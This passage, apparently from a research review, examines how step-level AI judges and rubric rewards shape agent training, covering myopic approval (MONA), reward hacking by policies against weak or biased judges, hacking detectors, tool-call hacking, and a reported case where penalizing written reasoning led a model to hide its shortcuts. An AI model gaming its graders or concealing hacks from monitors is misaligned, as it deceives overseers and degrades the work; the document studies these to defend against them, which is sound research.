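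Wu and colleagues then checked whether trained models follow this condition. Their agents can consult tools, at a penalty, before guessing a hidden answer, in a task small enough that the best strategy can be calculated exactly. The step rewards measure progress towards the answer, and a discount factor sets how much later progress counts towards an earlier action. The researchers tested the agents on histories where the best strategy and a short-sighted one lead to different actions. The step rewards mostly favoured the short-sighted strategy until the discount factor reached between 0.5 and 0.7, and the last violations of the condition disappeared between 0.9 and 0.95. The trained agents' choices shifted over the same range.

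A second experiment added a potential-based reward with deliberate errors that cancelled out over the trajectory. The agents still behaved much like those trained on the outcome alone. But the step rewards in these experiments came from formulas, so the results don't show how well the condition would hold with a learned judge.

### Opposite aims

Most engineering papers treat preserving the outcome-optimal behaviour as success. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) recommends that any system with step rewards from a language model either use potentials or justify not using them, because without them bad output from the model can change which policy is optimal. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) modifies a reward for good reasoning to guarantee that it also leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

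*TACO* (2026), a paper on tool use, cites the 1999 theorem to justify adding a step signal to the outcome reward, but acknowledges that the theorem doesn't strictly cover the method in practice, partly because of GRPO's normalization. SWE-TRACE tries to keep the test results decisive in a simpler way, with a fixed gap between the rewards for passing and failing attempts.

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) gives two reasons for this caution. Even a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can change which trajectory is best, and a bonus given at every step can teach an agent to put off finishing. Wu and colleagues' task also supports the caution, because the outcome there was a correct guess, so every departure from outcome-optimal behaviour was a mistake.

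Approval-direction is meant for cases where the outcome reward may be wrong. In the example with the tests, training that satisfies the ordering condition produces trivial tests, while training that violates it produces thorough ones. The second kind of training is defective by the usual engineering standard. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and give up some measured reward for behaviour that the overseer can understand. When the judge and the outcome reward rank different actions highest, a developer has to choose which to trust, because no method of combining them can preserve both rankings.

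### The methods compared

The table applies the three premises to the coding and research methods, with MONA's test-writing experiment for comparison. The last column rates how much each method's grades depend on outcomes, using MONA's six-point scale. Levels 1 and 2 are predictions by the overseer, and level 3 is a forecast by a stronger predictor. Levels 4 and 5 use results from the overseer finishing the task or the agent finishing it in a simulator. Level 6 amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning. Question marks show doubtful ratings.

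| Method | Rated before consequences? | Only its own rating? | Not fitted to success? | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONA, writing tests | yes | yes | yes | 2 |
| SWE-TRACE, training | no | no | no | 6 |
| SWE-TRACE, choosing actions | yes | no training | no | 3? |
| SWE-RM | no | no | no | 6 |
| TraceLift | quality score only | yes, a single step | quality score only | 4? |
| Counterfactual Rollout Replay | no | no | no | 6 |
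| SWE-MILE | no | no | no | 6 |
| ARCO | yes | no | no | 3? |
| AgentPRM, choosing actions | yes | no training | no | 3? |
| Dr.Credit | after the immediate result | no | yes | 2? |
| TRCA | after the immediate result | no | yes | 2? |
| DRACO | no | no | yes | 6? |

The scale assumes that each step gets credit only for its own grade, which is rarely true here. A 2 or 3 in the last column therefore describes only the grades, and the agent's training may be much closer to a 6.

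ARCO is the clearest case where a low number misleads. Its grader forecasts an action's contribution without seeing the result, rather like the prediction market in the third construction. But Tian and colleagues train the grader on the same agent's outcomes, and each action also gets credit for later scores.

Dr.Credit and TRCA are the closest to approval. TRCA's rules are fixed before training, and Farquhar and colleagues allow hand-written approval rules. Dr.Credit's judge follows written instructions, and Zhu and colleagues let it recognize any evidence that helps meet a criterion, without requiring a particular answer or order of searches. But the judge uses the same criteria that decide the report's mark, so it isn't entirely independent of the final reward.

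DRACO is hard to place on the scale because its judge sees everything the agent did but never the test results. The agent's training resembles ordinary reinforcement learning with a judge's verdict as the final reward. The scale measures how far grades depend on what happened, so it doesn't show whether a grade for the outcome came from a thoughtful judge or a crude test.

None of the coding or research methods meets all three premises. They most often fail the second, though Dr.Credit might be changed to meet it with little loss in performance. Zhu and colleagues' agent lost 2.3 points when its research turns received only their own credit, and 3.5 when they received only the outcome advantage. The judge's credit was thus slightly more useful than credit from the outcome, even on the measure the outcome reward was meant to improve. The gap is only about one point, and searches still inherited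 credit from pages opened later, but the result suggests that a developer could try something close to approval training without a large drop in performance.

### Ngo's arguments against myopic training

In an essay published more than four years before MONA, Ngo challenges the idea that the second premise matters at all. His first argument is practical. If an agent sends an email, a supervisor using ordinary training can wait for the reply before rewarding the agent, but one using myopic training has to decide immediately whether the email was a good idea. To train AlphaGo this way, its developers would have needed to understand the value of each move in advance, which Ngo thinks would have delayed the program by years or decades.

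Shah replied in the comments that somebody always has to predict long-term effects, since nobody can wait a hundred years to grade an action. He would rather have a supervisor do this, with AI help, than trust the agent with it. His reply is good for very long tasks but weaker for a bug fix, where reliable results arrive within minutes.

Ngo's second argument is mathematical. Let M(*s*, *a*) be the approval that a supervisor gives to action *a* in state *s*. Ordinary, far-sighted training has the same best policy as myopic training on M if the reward is

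R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′)

where the last term is the highest approval available at the next step. In the example with the tests, and without discounting, the thorough tests get 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and the trivial ones get 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2. Adding the program's later score of 0.5 or 1.0 gives 0.9 and 0.8. The agent writes thorough tests even though its training counts later rewards.

This shows that myopic training isn't necessary as long as total credit ranks the actions in the same order as their individual ratings do. But the conversion achieves this by subtracting from each action's reward the approval that the action makes available later, and none of the methods in the table does this. It also requires the developer to have the approval ratings already. Shah asked why anyone would then convert them, since the agent can identify the best action directly from the ratings, and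 the conversion makes it work that out again.

Conversely, if the supervisor's rating equals the best total reward obtainable after an action, myopic training favours the same behaviour as ordinary training, including any long-term plan that exploits the reward (third row of the first table). Myopic training therefore doesn't protect against a judge that has learned to predict the wrong thing.

Shah defends myopic training mainly by arguing that a small mistake in a reward can make a disastrous plan score highest, whereas a small mistake in approval is unlikely to. In the example, the mistake is the score of 1.0 for a program that passes only trivial tests. If each step gets credit only for its own grade, this mistake affects how the agent writes programs but not how it writes tests.

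Ngo objected to counting errors by the number of steps they affect, because a single flaw in how the supervisor forms judgments could distort many ratings at once. Another participant thought it would still be hard for many separate ratings to all favour a dangerous plan. Ngo replied that the ratings aren't independent if the supervisor always asks whether an action will lead to the same goal. This seems right for an AI judge that applies one rubric to every step, so how well step ratings protect against dangerous plans depends on whether the judge's mistakes are scattered or systematic.

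Ngo's third argument is that a supervisor can be manipulated by their own predictions of what the agent will do. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to include propaganda for AI. To rate the first paragraph, the supervisor has to imagine the rest of the book, and the propaganda they imagine may persuade them. If they can't predict the book in that much detail, Ngo argues, they can't train an agent whose plans depend on such details. For example, an agent building a rocket may need to make exactly the right bolts months before using them, and the supervisor has to know that those bolts are worth making.

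MONA largely accepts the second half of this dilemma, since its agents give up any good plan that the overseer can't follow. Shah's answer in 2020 was to make the overseer more capable than the agent, for example by letting AI systems debate in front of it. Ngo had mainly been considering such overseers too. He thought the disagreement would depend on how the methods for building them work, and left that question open.

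### Judges have to predict outcomes too

A related objection is that the distinction is artificial, because a competent judge of actions has to think about results. For example, a judge can't tell whether opening a file is sensible without some idea of what it might lead to. The debate under Ngo's essay used the example of an agent that collects berries. Ngo argued that if a reward for berries gives the agent a reason to seek power, so does a supervisor who approves of whatever leads to more berries. Shah replied that the supervisor would disapprove on seeing the agent try to take over the world.

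Each is right about a different kind of supervisor. One kind predicts how many berries an action will produce and reports that number. The other predicts what will happen and then decides whether it is acceptable. Christiano's overseer is the second kind, and it can do any amount of prediction without violating the first premise.

The same difference appears in the example with the tests. Two judges might both predict that trivial tests will raise the program's score to 1.0. A judge asked to forecast the score would rate those tests highly, while a judge asked whether the tests will help produce a working program would mark them down for the same reason. Better foresight makes a judge more useful if it is assessing whether the program will work, but more dangerous if it is forecasting the score. Developers should therefore check what question the judge answers and what data it was trained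 on to answer it. The rubric criterion "makes progress" is ambiguous because progress could mean a better program or a higher score.

### Whether a mixture keeps part of the benefit

A method that breaks one of the three premises could still be safer than a pure outcome reward. Suppose the test-writing step gets its own grade plus a fraction *w* of the program's later score. Thorough tests earn 0.9 + 0.5*w* and trivial ones earn 0.8 + 1.0*w*, so the agent still earns more by writing thorough tests as long as *w* is below 0.2. Below that threshold, the 0.1 that trivial tests lose in the judge's grade outweighs what they gain from the program's higher score.

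How low the weight *w* on later scores must be depends on how much an action can raise those scores. If trivial tests raised the score by 0.5 at each of ten later steps, and all ten scores had the same weight, *w* would have to be below 0.02. TRCA's discount factor of 0.95 gives the next step's score nearly full weight. SWE-MILE gives it only 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, which would be just low enough in the two-step example, but it also adds the whole attempt's outcome advantage to every step.

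Farquhar and colleagues propose a mixture in which the agent gets credit for the rewards of the next M steps, and the overseer's approval stands in for everything after that. This rule cuts off later rewards completely at the horizon, whereas a discount makes them fade gradually. The rewards within the horizon still influence how the agent will act at later steps, which in turn affects the credit for earlier ones. The researchers expect this to be more benign than ordinary training but find its effects hard to predict. An intermediate horizon worked in their box-pushing experiments.

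Ngo also ended his essay in favour of a mixture, but he started with far-sighted training and wanted to add some myopic supervision. Dr.Credit and TRCA have roughly that form. To find out how much protection this mixture provides, someone would have to train these agents on tasks with a known multi-step hack and vary only the share of credit that comes from later steps.

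## What happens when an agent is trained against an AI judge

In true step-by-step approval, as in MONA, each step gets only its own grade, and the judge gives it before anyone knows the consequences. This doesn't prevent single-step reward hacking. If the judge overrates some kind of action, training still makes the agent take it more often.

### Quality, bias and noise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum:

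score = true quality + bias + noise

True quality is what the developer wants. Bias comes from features the judge consistently favours for no good reason, such as length or a confident tone. Noise varies at random from one grading to the next.

Random errors in the judge's scores raise the score of a bad action as often as that of a good one, so over thousands of attempts they slow learning without favouring any behaviour. A bias that adds the same amount to every attempt's score has no effect, because GRPO subtracts the mean score of the group of attempts. Bias is harmful when it differs between attempts, because the agent can change its behaviour to increase it, and this raises the reward exactly as much as an equal gain in quality.

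Suppose an agent tries four edits for the blank-date bug, and the judge adds 0.2 to an edit's score whenever the agent confidently claims that the edit handles every case. The numbers are invented, and the example leaves out noise.

| Edit | True quality | Bias | Judge's score | Advantage from the score | Advantage from quality alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | +1 |
| 2, with the claim | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | +1.41 | −1 |
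| 3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | +1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −1.41 | −1 |

Training reinforces only Edit 2, even though it is one of the two worst edits. In later rounds, more and more edits will include the claim. Once they all do, the bias is the same in every score and no longer affects the advantages, but by then the agent has learned to include the claim.

Wang and colleagues call it reward hacking when average bias rises while average quality stays level or falls. In an ordinary training run, nobody can see bias and quality separately. Researchers have got around this by comparing the judge with better judges or by building a judge whose bias they already know.

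### A cheap judge checked by three stronger ones

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used better judges in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They work at Scale AI, which also produced *Rubrics as Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and science questions, using GPT-4o-mini, the judge from *Rubrics as Rewards*, in some runs and the stronger, more expensive GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of three models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers against the same rubrics, but its grades weren't used in training.

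On answers from the untrained policy, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of each.

Every 25 rounds of training, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the training judge had just started giving credit. They then calculated how many of these the whole panel rejected:

exploitation rate = weight of the new credits that all three panel members reject / weight of all the new credits

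If the judge newly credits 20 equally weighted criteria and the panel unanimously rejects 13 of them, the rate is 65%.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The training reward climbed steeply, while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern when trained on the medical questions under the weak judge. Their rate also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

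Results on HealthBench were similar. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 29.3% after 200 rounds and had lost a quarter of its gain by round 450. The policy trained with the strong judge finished at 31.6%.

The 15% to 28% that remained under the strong judge may not all be hacking. On a separate set of answers graded by medical and science experts, GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts about as well as the panel members did. Some of the rejections could therefore be disagreements between equally good judges, though all three panel members had to reject a credit for it to count as rejected. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained only once in each setting.

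### The mistakes that earned credit

Across the four main runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 credits that the whole panel rejected, and had a language model sort them by type of mistake. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted an answer that met only some of them. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer implied but never stated, or for a claim without the required explanation. In the remaining 29%, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the specific point. For example, a judge using the rubric for the Tacoma Narrows Bridge might accept "the wind caused it" as attributing the collapse to flutter.

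GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but both judges made the different types in nearly the same proportions, which hardly changed during training. The policies seem to have gained more and more credit from weaknesses that both judges had from the start. A developer could therefore probably find many of these weaknesses by auditing the judge before training.

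### An accurate judge with an incomplete rubric

A policy can also exploit a judge that applies the rubric correctly if the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare medical answers from the untrained model with answers from the policy trained under the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of the questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not.

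On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The answers became 2.8 times as long.

The rubrics may explain much of this. About 90% of their weight was on criteria that reward including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Under 9% was on criteria that require the judge to check whether a claim is true or whether something undesirable is absent. During training, the share of criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong. The researchers found only a correlation and didn't test the explanation by changing the weights.

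The preference for the untrained model is probably somewhat exaggerated. In the comparison without rubrics, the judges had instructions to pay special attention to false claims and to rank a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. This standard is sensible for medical advice, but it penalizes much the same faults that the policy had picked up in training.

### Judges with a planted bias

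Wang and colleagues deliberately built a bias into the reward in their system, CHERRL. An ordinary judge scores the answer against the rubric, and a second judge checks for one particular feature, which earns the answer a bonus of 0.5. The ordinary judge's score serves as the measure of quality, though that judge has its own biases.

Researchers trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of tasks that tests how well a model follows instructions. On each, they tried separate bonuses for certain words, a certain layout, phrases that wish the reader well, and praise of the answer within the answer. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. The exceptions were good wishes on VerInstruct and layout on HealthBench, possibly because those features were too rare there for the model to come across them.

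Hacking began anywhere from round 68 to round 478, and a simple statistic largely predicted when. Wang and colleagues used the first 60 rounds, before any hacking, to calculate an odds ratio comparing how often the feature appeared in successful and unsuccessful answers. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful ones.

| Tasks and favoured feature | Odds ratio | Round when hacking began |
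|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct, layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| HealthBench, good wishes | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench, certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

When a feature tends to accompany good work, training for quality makes it more common, and the policy soon starts receiving the bonus for it. Training for quality held self-praise back for hundreds of rounds because it tended to accompany bad work.

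In both sets of tasks, the policy discovered self-praise last, but self-praise did the most damage. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8, a policy trained without any planted bias scored 47.4, and the policy trained with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1. A short training run with no visible problems is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe to use in a longer one.

An outside AI judge can also miss the damage. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark scored by an AI judge, the self-praising policy from VerInstruct got 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the policy trained without the bonus. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge has some of the same biases.

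### Detecting when the hacking began

Because the starting point of the hacking is known in CHERRL, Wang and colleagues could use it to test detectors. Their own detector is an AI agent that reads the training logs. It sees the questions, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compares early answers with late ones, guesses which feature the policy is exploiting, measures how that feature spreads, and narrows down the round in which it began to spread.

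The best version found the hacking in all six runs, and its estimates of when the hacking began were off by an average of 20 rounds. Most of that error came from the layout run, where the hacking grew so gradually that any starting point between rounds 301 and 443 was defensible. Claude Code, a general coding agent, also found the hacking in every run, but its average error ranged from 33 to 70 rounds depending on the underlying model. Simpler monitors that looked at each round separately missed the hacking in three of the six runs, and showing them the scores didn't help.

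These figures cover only runs in which hacking occurred, so they don't measure false alarms. Each run also had a single planted bias, while a real judge has many biases at once, which might be harder for a detector to separate.

Mahmoud and colleagues offer a cheaper warning sign that needs no outside judge. They show the policy the rubric, let it write answers, and then calculate how likely the same policy would have been to write those answers without seeing the rubric:

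gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it

The gap is normally negative and moves towards zero as the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria unprompted. Under the weak judge, it stopped closing partway through training, within 100 rounds of the peak in the panel's score, while the training judge's score kept rising almost to the end. In tests with three sizes of policy, a developer who stopped training when the gap was smallest would have lost at most 0.13% of the panel's reward, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for one who relied on the training judge. The panel's score mostly levelled off rather than collapsing, so even stopping late lost little by this measure.

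### Stronger judges

The most direct remedy is to replace GPT-4o-mini with a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, which greatly reduced the exploitation rate. It also reduced the loss of quality that the panel found when it compared answers without rubrics. Training under the weak judge lowered overall quality by 2.26 points out of seven in medicine and 1.65 in science, while training under the strong judge lowered it by 0.95 and 0.31.

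A better judge costs more, and training has to run it on every attempt. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini. A better judge also can't supply criteria that the rubric lacks, so both policies still lost quality.

### Leaving out criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the cheap judge but changes the rubric slightly each round. For each question, the training program randomly ignores a fraction of the criteria, always keeping at least three, and computes the reward from the rest. All attempts at a question in the same round are scored on the same reduced rubric, so their rewards remain comparable. The judge still reads the full rubric in one pass, so the method requires no extra judging.

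On average, ignoring criteria only scales the differences between attempts up or down, and GRPO's normalization removes the scale. The effect comes from noise. If each criterion has a probability *f* of dropping out, the variance this adds to an attempt's lead over its group is

f(1 − f) × sum of (each criterion's contribution to the lead)²

Suppose two answers are both 0.8 ahead of their group before normalization. The first gets its whole lead from one criterion, and the second gets 0.2 from each of four. With *f* at 50%, both have an average lead of 0.4, but the standard deviation is 0.4 for the first and 0.2 for the second. An answer that gets ahead by exploiting a single criterion therefore receives a much less reliable signal. Yang and colleagues regard this as an intuition for why the method works, and haven't shown that it is the mechanism.

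Researchers trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They then tested the models on two other benchmarks, HealthBench-Hard (medical) and ResearchQA (science), using a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% on HealthBench-Hard after about 240 rounds and then got worse, while GPT-4o-mini's score for it rose to 72%. On ResearchQA, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. The table shows Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores for the same model.

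| Criteria ignored | Medicine, peak | Medicine, rounds 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, rounds 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Even with half the criteria ignored, the science score fell by 16 points from its peak. In medicine, the peak scores with and without dropout barely differ, so a developer who knew when to stop training would have done about as well without it. Dropout is most useful to developers who can't afford a stronger judge to find the stopping point.

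Smaller models also benefited from ignoring some of the criteria, by up to 3 points in medicine, though the best fraction to ignore varied and one setting gained nothing. Ignoring 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than ignoring none, presumably because the rest covered too little of what makes an answer good.

Rubrics often contain overlapping criteria, which weakens the method. If two criteria express the same requirement and each is dropped half the time, the requirement disappears only a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which gave better results at every model size.

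They also tested an existing method that does the opposite, giving more weight to the criteria that best separate one attempt from another. It averaged 27.0 in medicine, compared with 28.2 for ordinary training. The researchers suggest that the policy may be learning to game the criteria that get more weight. DR Tulu also favours criteria on which the answers differ, but it keeps writing new ones, so it may avoid this problem.

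### Repairing the rubric before training

Dropout can't fill gaps in a rubric. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for the gaps before training starts, by having AI models attack each rubric and repair it:

1. An attacker writes an answer that should meet every criterion but contains a serious defect.
2. One judge checks that the answer gets full marks, and another confirms that the defect is real and serious.
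3. A repairer revises the rubric, with a record of past attacks to help it preserve earlier fixes.
4. The system accepts the revision if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer agrees that the other valid criteria are intact.

This continues for up to seven rounds. In one simple example, the answer to a question about the capital of France is correctly given as Paris, but the city is placed in Asia. The original rubric covers only the city's name, so the answer gets full marks until the repairer adds a criterion for the location.

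The researchers measured the rubrics' quality by how often they led a judge to score the better of two answers higher. Across nine sets of comparisons, the repaired rubrics averaged 77.1%, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method and 70.1% for rubrics that the same model wrote in one attempt. When the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing out a bad answer, the average fell to 71.7%. The repaired rubrics were hardly any longer than the originals, so the gain came from improving the criteria rather than adding more.

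The researchers then trained three small policies on rubrics for 2,000 user requests. RubricArmor gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures. One measure was how often an AI judge preferred the policy's answers to a fixed set of other answers, adjusted for length. On this measure, Qwen2.5-7B scored 28.9% before training, 32.4% with the best rival method and 33.6% with RubricArmor.

The lead on scores adjusted for length and formatting is indirect evidence of less reward hacking, since padding is a common hack. But unlike the Rubric Dropout team, the researchers didn't track a stronger judge's score during training, so it isn't clear whether the repaired rubrics prevent the decline or only delay it. Each rubric also takes many model calls to produce, and a mistaken defect report can make a rubric worse. An attacker that looks for exploits before training may also miss ones that a policy finds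 after hundreds of rounds of training.

### Searches made for show

The experiments above all concern single written answers. There is less evidence on agents, but it includes a kind of reward hacking that a single answer doesn't allow, in which the agent takes a step only because that step is rewarded.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, call this *tool-call hacking*. They study research agents that can search the web, read pages, and consult document collections or databases. The usual reward for such agents combines correctly formatted tool calls with a correct final answer:

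reward = λ × format + (1 − λ) × answer

Here λ is a weight between 0 and 1. Neither part depends on whether the agent used its search results, so an agent that can guess the answer earns full marks even if it ignores them all.

Ma and colleagues describe two signs of this. The first is that the agent settles on a narrow set of tools, as an earlier agent called DeepResearcher increasingly did during training. This is the weaker evidence, since one tool may simply be the best. The second is that changing the content of the search results doesn't affect the agent's reasoning or its answer.

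Their remedy makes the agent declare after each search whether the results were helpful and, if so, cite the specific items. A program gives +1 for a valid and consistent declaration and −1 otherwise. An agent could still make these declarations without basing them on the evidence, so a second reward tests for this. The program degrades the cited evidence and rewards the agent by the drop in its probability of calling that evidence helpful. A drop from 0.9 to 0.2 gives a reward of 0.7, and no change gives 0. A further reward checks that the final answer agrees with the evidence, and training gradually shifts its emphasis from the steps to the correctness of the answer.

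The researchers report that this reduces tool-call hacking and that the agent keeps using a moderate variety of tools. The test shows that the agent's declaration responds to the evidence, but the agent's answer may still not depend on that evidence.

The reward that caused the problem came from a format check and an answer check, not from an AI judge scoring each step, but a judge's scores can cause the same problem. *DEEPRUBRIC* and DR Tulu both include some reward for searching. Dr.Credit is stricter because a page must contain new evidence to earn credit, but it earns that credit even if the agent never uses the evidence in the report.

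### Penalizing the written reasoning

An agent can also write its reasoning, the text it writes to itself before it acts, to look good to the judge. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google accidentally let a penalty for shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main passage. Google estimated the effect by analysing a small training run that wasn't part of any production model.

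During that run, open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, measured by how often related terms appeared, but the shortcuts themselves did not become rarer. Solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning from the grader, so the penalty probably caused the drop in discussion.

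If the number of shortcuts grew in line with those features, every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 by the end. Shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell from about 89 to 80. The model still mentioned most of its shortcuts, but a count of incriminating words would have shown a dramatic improvement while the behaviour was getting worse.

To illustrate the incentive with invented numbers, suppose an honest attempt earns 0.5 on average, a shortcut earns 1.0, and the penalty for discussing a shortcut is 0.6.

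| Behaviour | Reward for the result | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Shortcut, discussed in the reasoning | 1.0 | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| Shortcut, not discussed | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The penalty does make an open shortcut worse than an honest attempt. But the agent can avoid the penalty without losing any reward by leaving out the sentence that reveals the shortcut, whereas giving up the shortcut lowers its reward by 0.5. If the judge penalizes the *action*, such as an edit that tampers with the tests, the agent has to change the edit or disguise it. A weak judge may miss the disguise, but disguising an edit is usually harder than leaving out a sentence.

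Developers therefore have good reason to grade what an agent does and leave its reasoning out of the reward, so that the reasoning remains useful for spotting hacks. Dragan and Popa give the accident as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Even without an explicit rule about reasoning, a judge creates the same pressure if it reads the reasoning and lowers the grade when it finds something suspicious. Dr.Credit's judge, for one, reads what the agent wrote before opening each page.

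Hiding the agent's reasoning from the judge makes some steps harder to grade, because the reasoning often shows whether a fruitless search was a sensible idea or a lazy one. One compromise is to grade an explanation that the agent writes for the overseer, as MONA allows, and keep the reasoning before it private. The agent then has less incentive to censor its reasoning. The problem is smaller in mathematics, because the written steps of a solution are the work itself.

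Google's accident is also relevant to internal approval-direction, in which approval also covers how the agent searches for actions. The obvious way to train this would be to have a judge read the agent's reasoning and reward the thoughts it approves of. In Google's run, that kind of pressure changed what the model wrote about its shortcuts but didn't stop it from taking them.

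## Whether an AI judge can take the overseer's place

The benefits promised in Christiano's 2014 proposal, such as graceful failure and easy correction, don't automatically carry over when a language model with a rubric replaces the human overseer. This is true even if the developer gets the training right, so that each step earns only its own grade and the judge gives that grade before anyone knows the result. The overseer in the proposal, Hugh, was a person who could take his time, ask for help and change his mind. The benefits depend on who can notice a bad grade and who can change the standard behind it.

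### A frozen judge weaker than the agent

If training improves the agent but not the judge, the agent may become more capable than the judge. The training program then cannot catch mistakes that the judge misses, but the developer can catch them by checking the agent's work against correct answers or a stronger judge. Only the developer can change the standard used to judge the work.

Christiano expected a careless overseer to end up with a lazy worker and soon notice. In relevant experiments, Haosen Wang's *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) trained two small models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on grade-school mathematics. A frozen judge provided the reward by reading each problem and solution, without the correct answer, and assessing whether the final answer was right. The table shows six of the twelve combinations.

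| Policy | Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before training | Wrong answers accepted, rounds 101–150 | Policy's accuracy, start | Policy's accuracy, round 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 45% | 99% | 33% | 9% |
| 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 27% | 86% | 33% | 25% |
| 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 16% | 47% | 33% | 33% |
| 1.5 billion | Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 55% | 99% | 61% | 47% |
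| 1.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 56% | 98% | 61% | 43% |
| 1.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 22% | 54% | 61% | 61% |

When Wang used the correct answers as the reward instead, the larger policy gained about 5 points. The smaller policy didn't clearly improve even then, so its lack of progress under the best judge isn't necessarily due to the judge.

In one solution that the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted, the policy correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. Anyone who checked the sum would notice the error, but nobody checks it in automated training. These results support half of Christiano's claim, since the policy only got sums wrong and didn't work against anyone. They contradict the other half, because under the weaker judges the policy's grades went up while its accuracy went down.

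Wang's results suggest that how soon an agent learns to fool its judge depends more on the judge's quality than on the gap in ability between them. The 3-billion-parameter judge was six times the size of the small policy, and the 7-billion-parameter judge was five times the size of the larger one. If the gap were the cause, the smaller judge should have lasted at least as long as the larger one, but its policy fooled it 2.6 to 3.5 times sooner, depending on the threshold. Wang couldn't formally separate the two explanations with only twelve combinations. The one judge that was smaller than its policy solved the problems about as well as the policy, so these experiments don't really test a judge that is much weaker than the agent.

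Testing a judge before training may not reveal how much reward hacking it will allow. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes judges that did about equally well on a fixed test, although the more capable ones tended to allow less reward hacking in training. Letting the judge reason before it grades seems to help. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), training with judges that didn't reason led to severe reward hacking, while training with reasoning judges also raised the scores a stronger model gave the policy. But that stronger model was itself an AI judge, so the policy may partly have learned tricks that work on both judges.

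### A judge that knows more than the agent

A judge with an answer key can catch mistakes it would otherwise miss, and the developer sees these as low grades. But whoever writes the key sets the standard, so if the key is wrong, an agent that reproduces the error gets full marks, and the failure stays hidden until somebody checks the key.

Even with the key, the judge also lacks some of what the agent knows. Arbital's wiki page *Informed oversight* warns that one agent can struggle to oversee another even if the overseer is smarter. When an overseer rewards an agent's output, maximizing the reward is as good as maximizing the output's true value only if the agent can't predict where the two differ. The page calls the difficulty of meeting this condition a serious obstacle to approval-directed agents.

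For example, the agent might fix the blank-date bug by copying a function from a project whose licence forbids it. A judge that has the official fix can confirm that the edit is correct, but it may be unable to tell where the code came from, because the official fix doesn't show what the agent did.

### A judge trained alongside the agent

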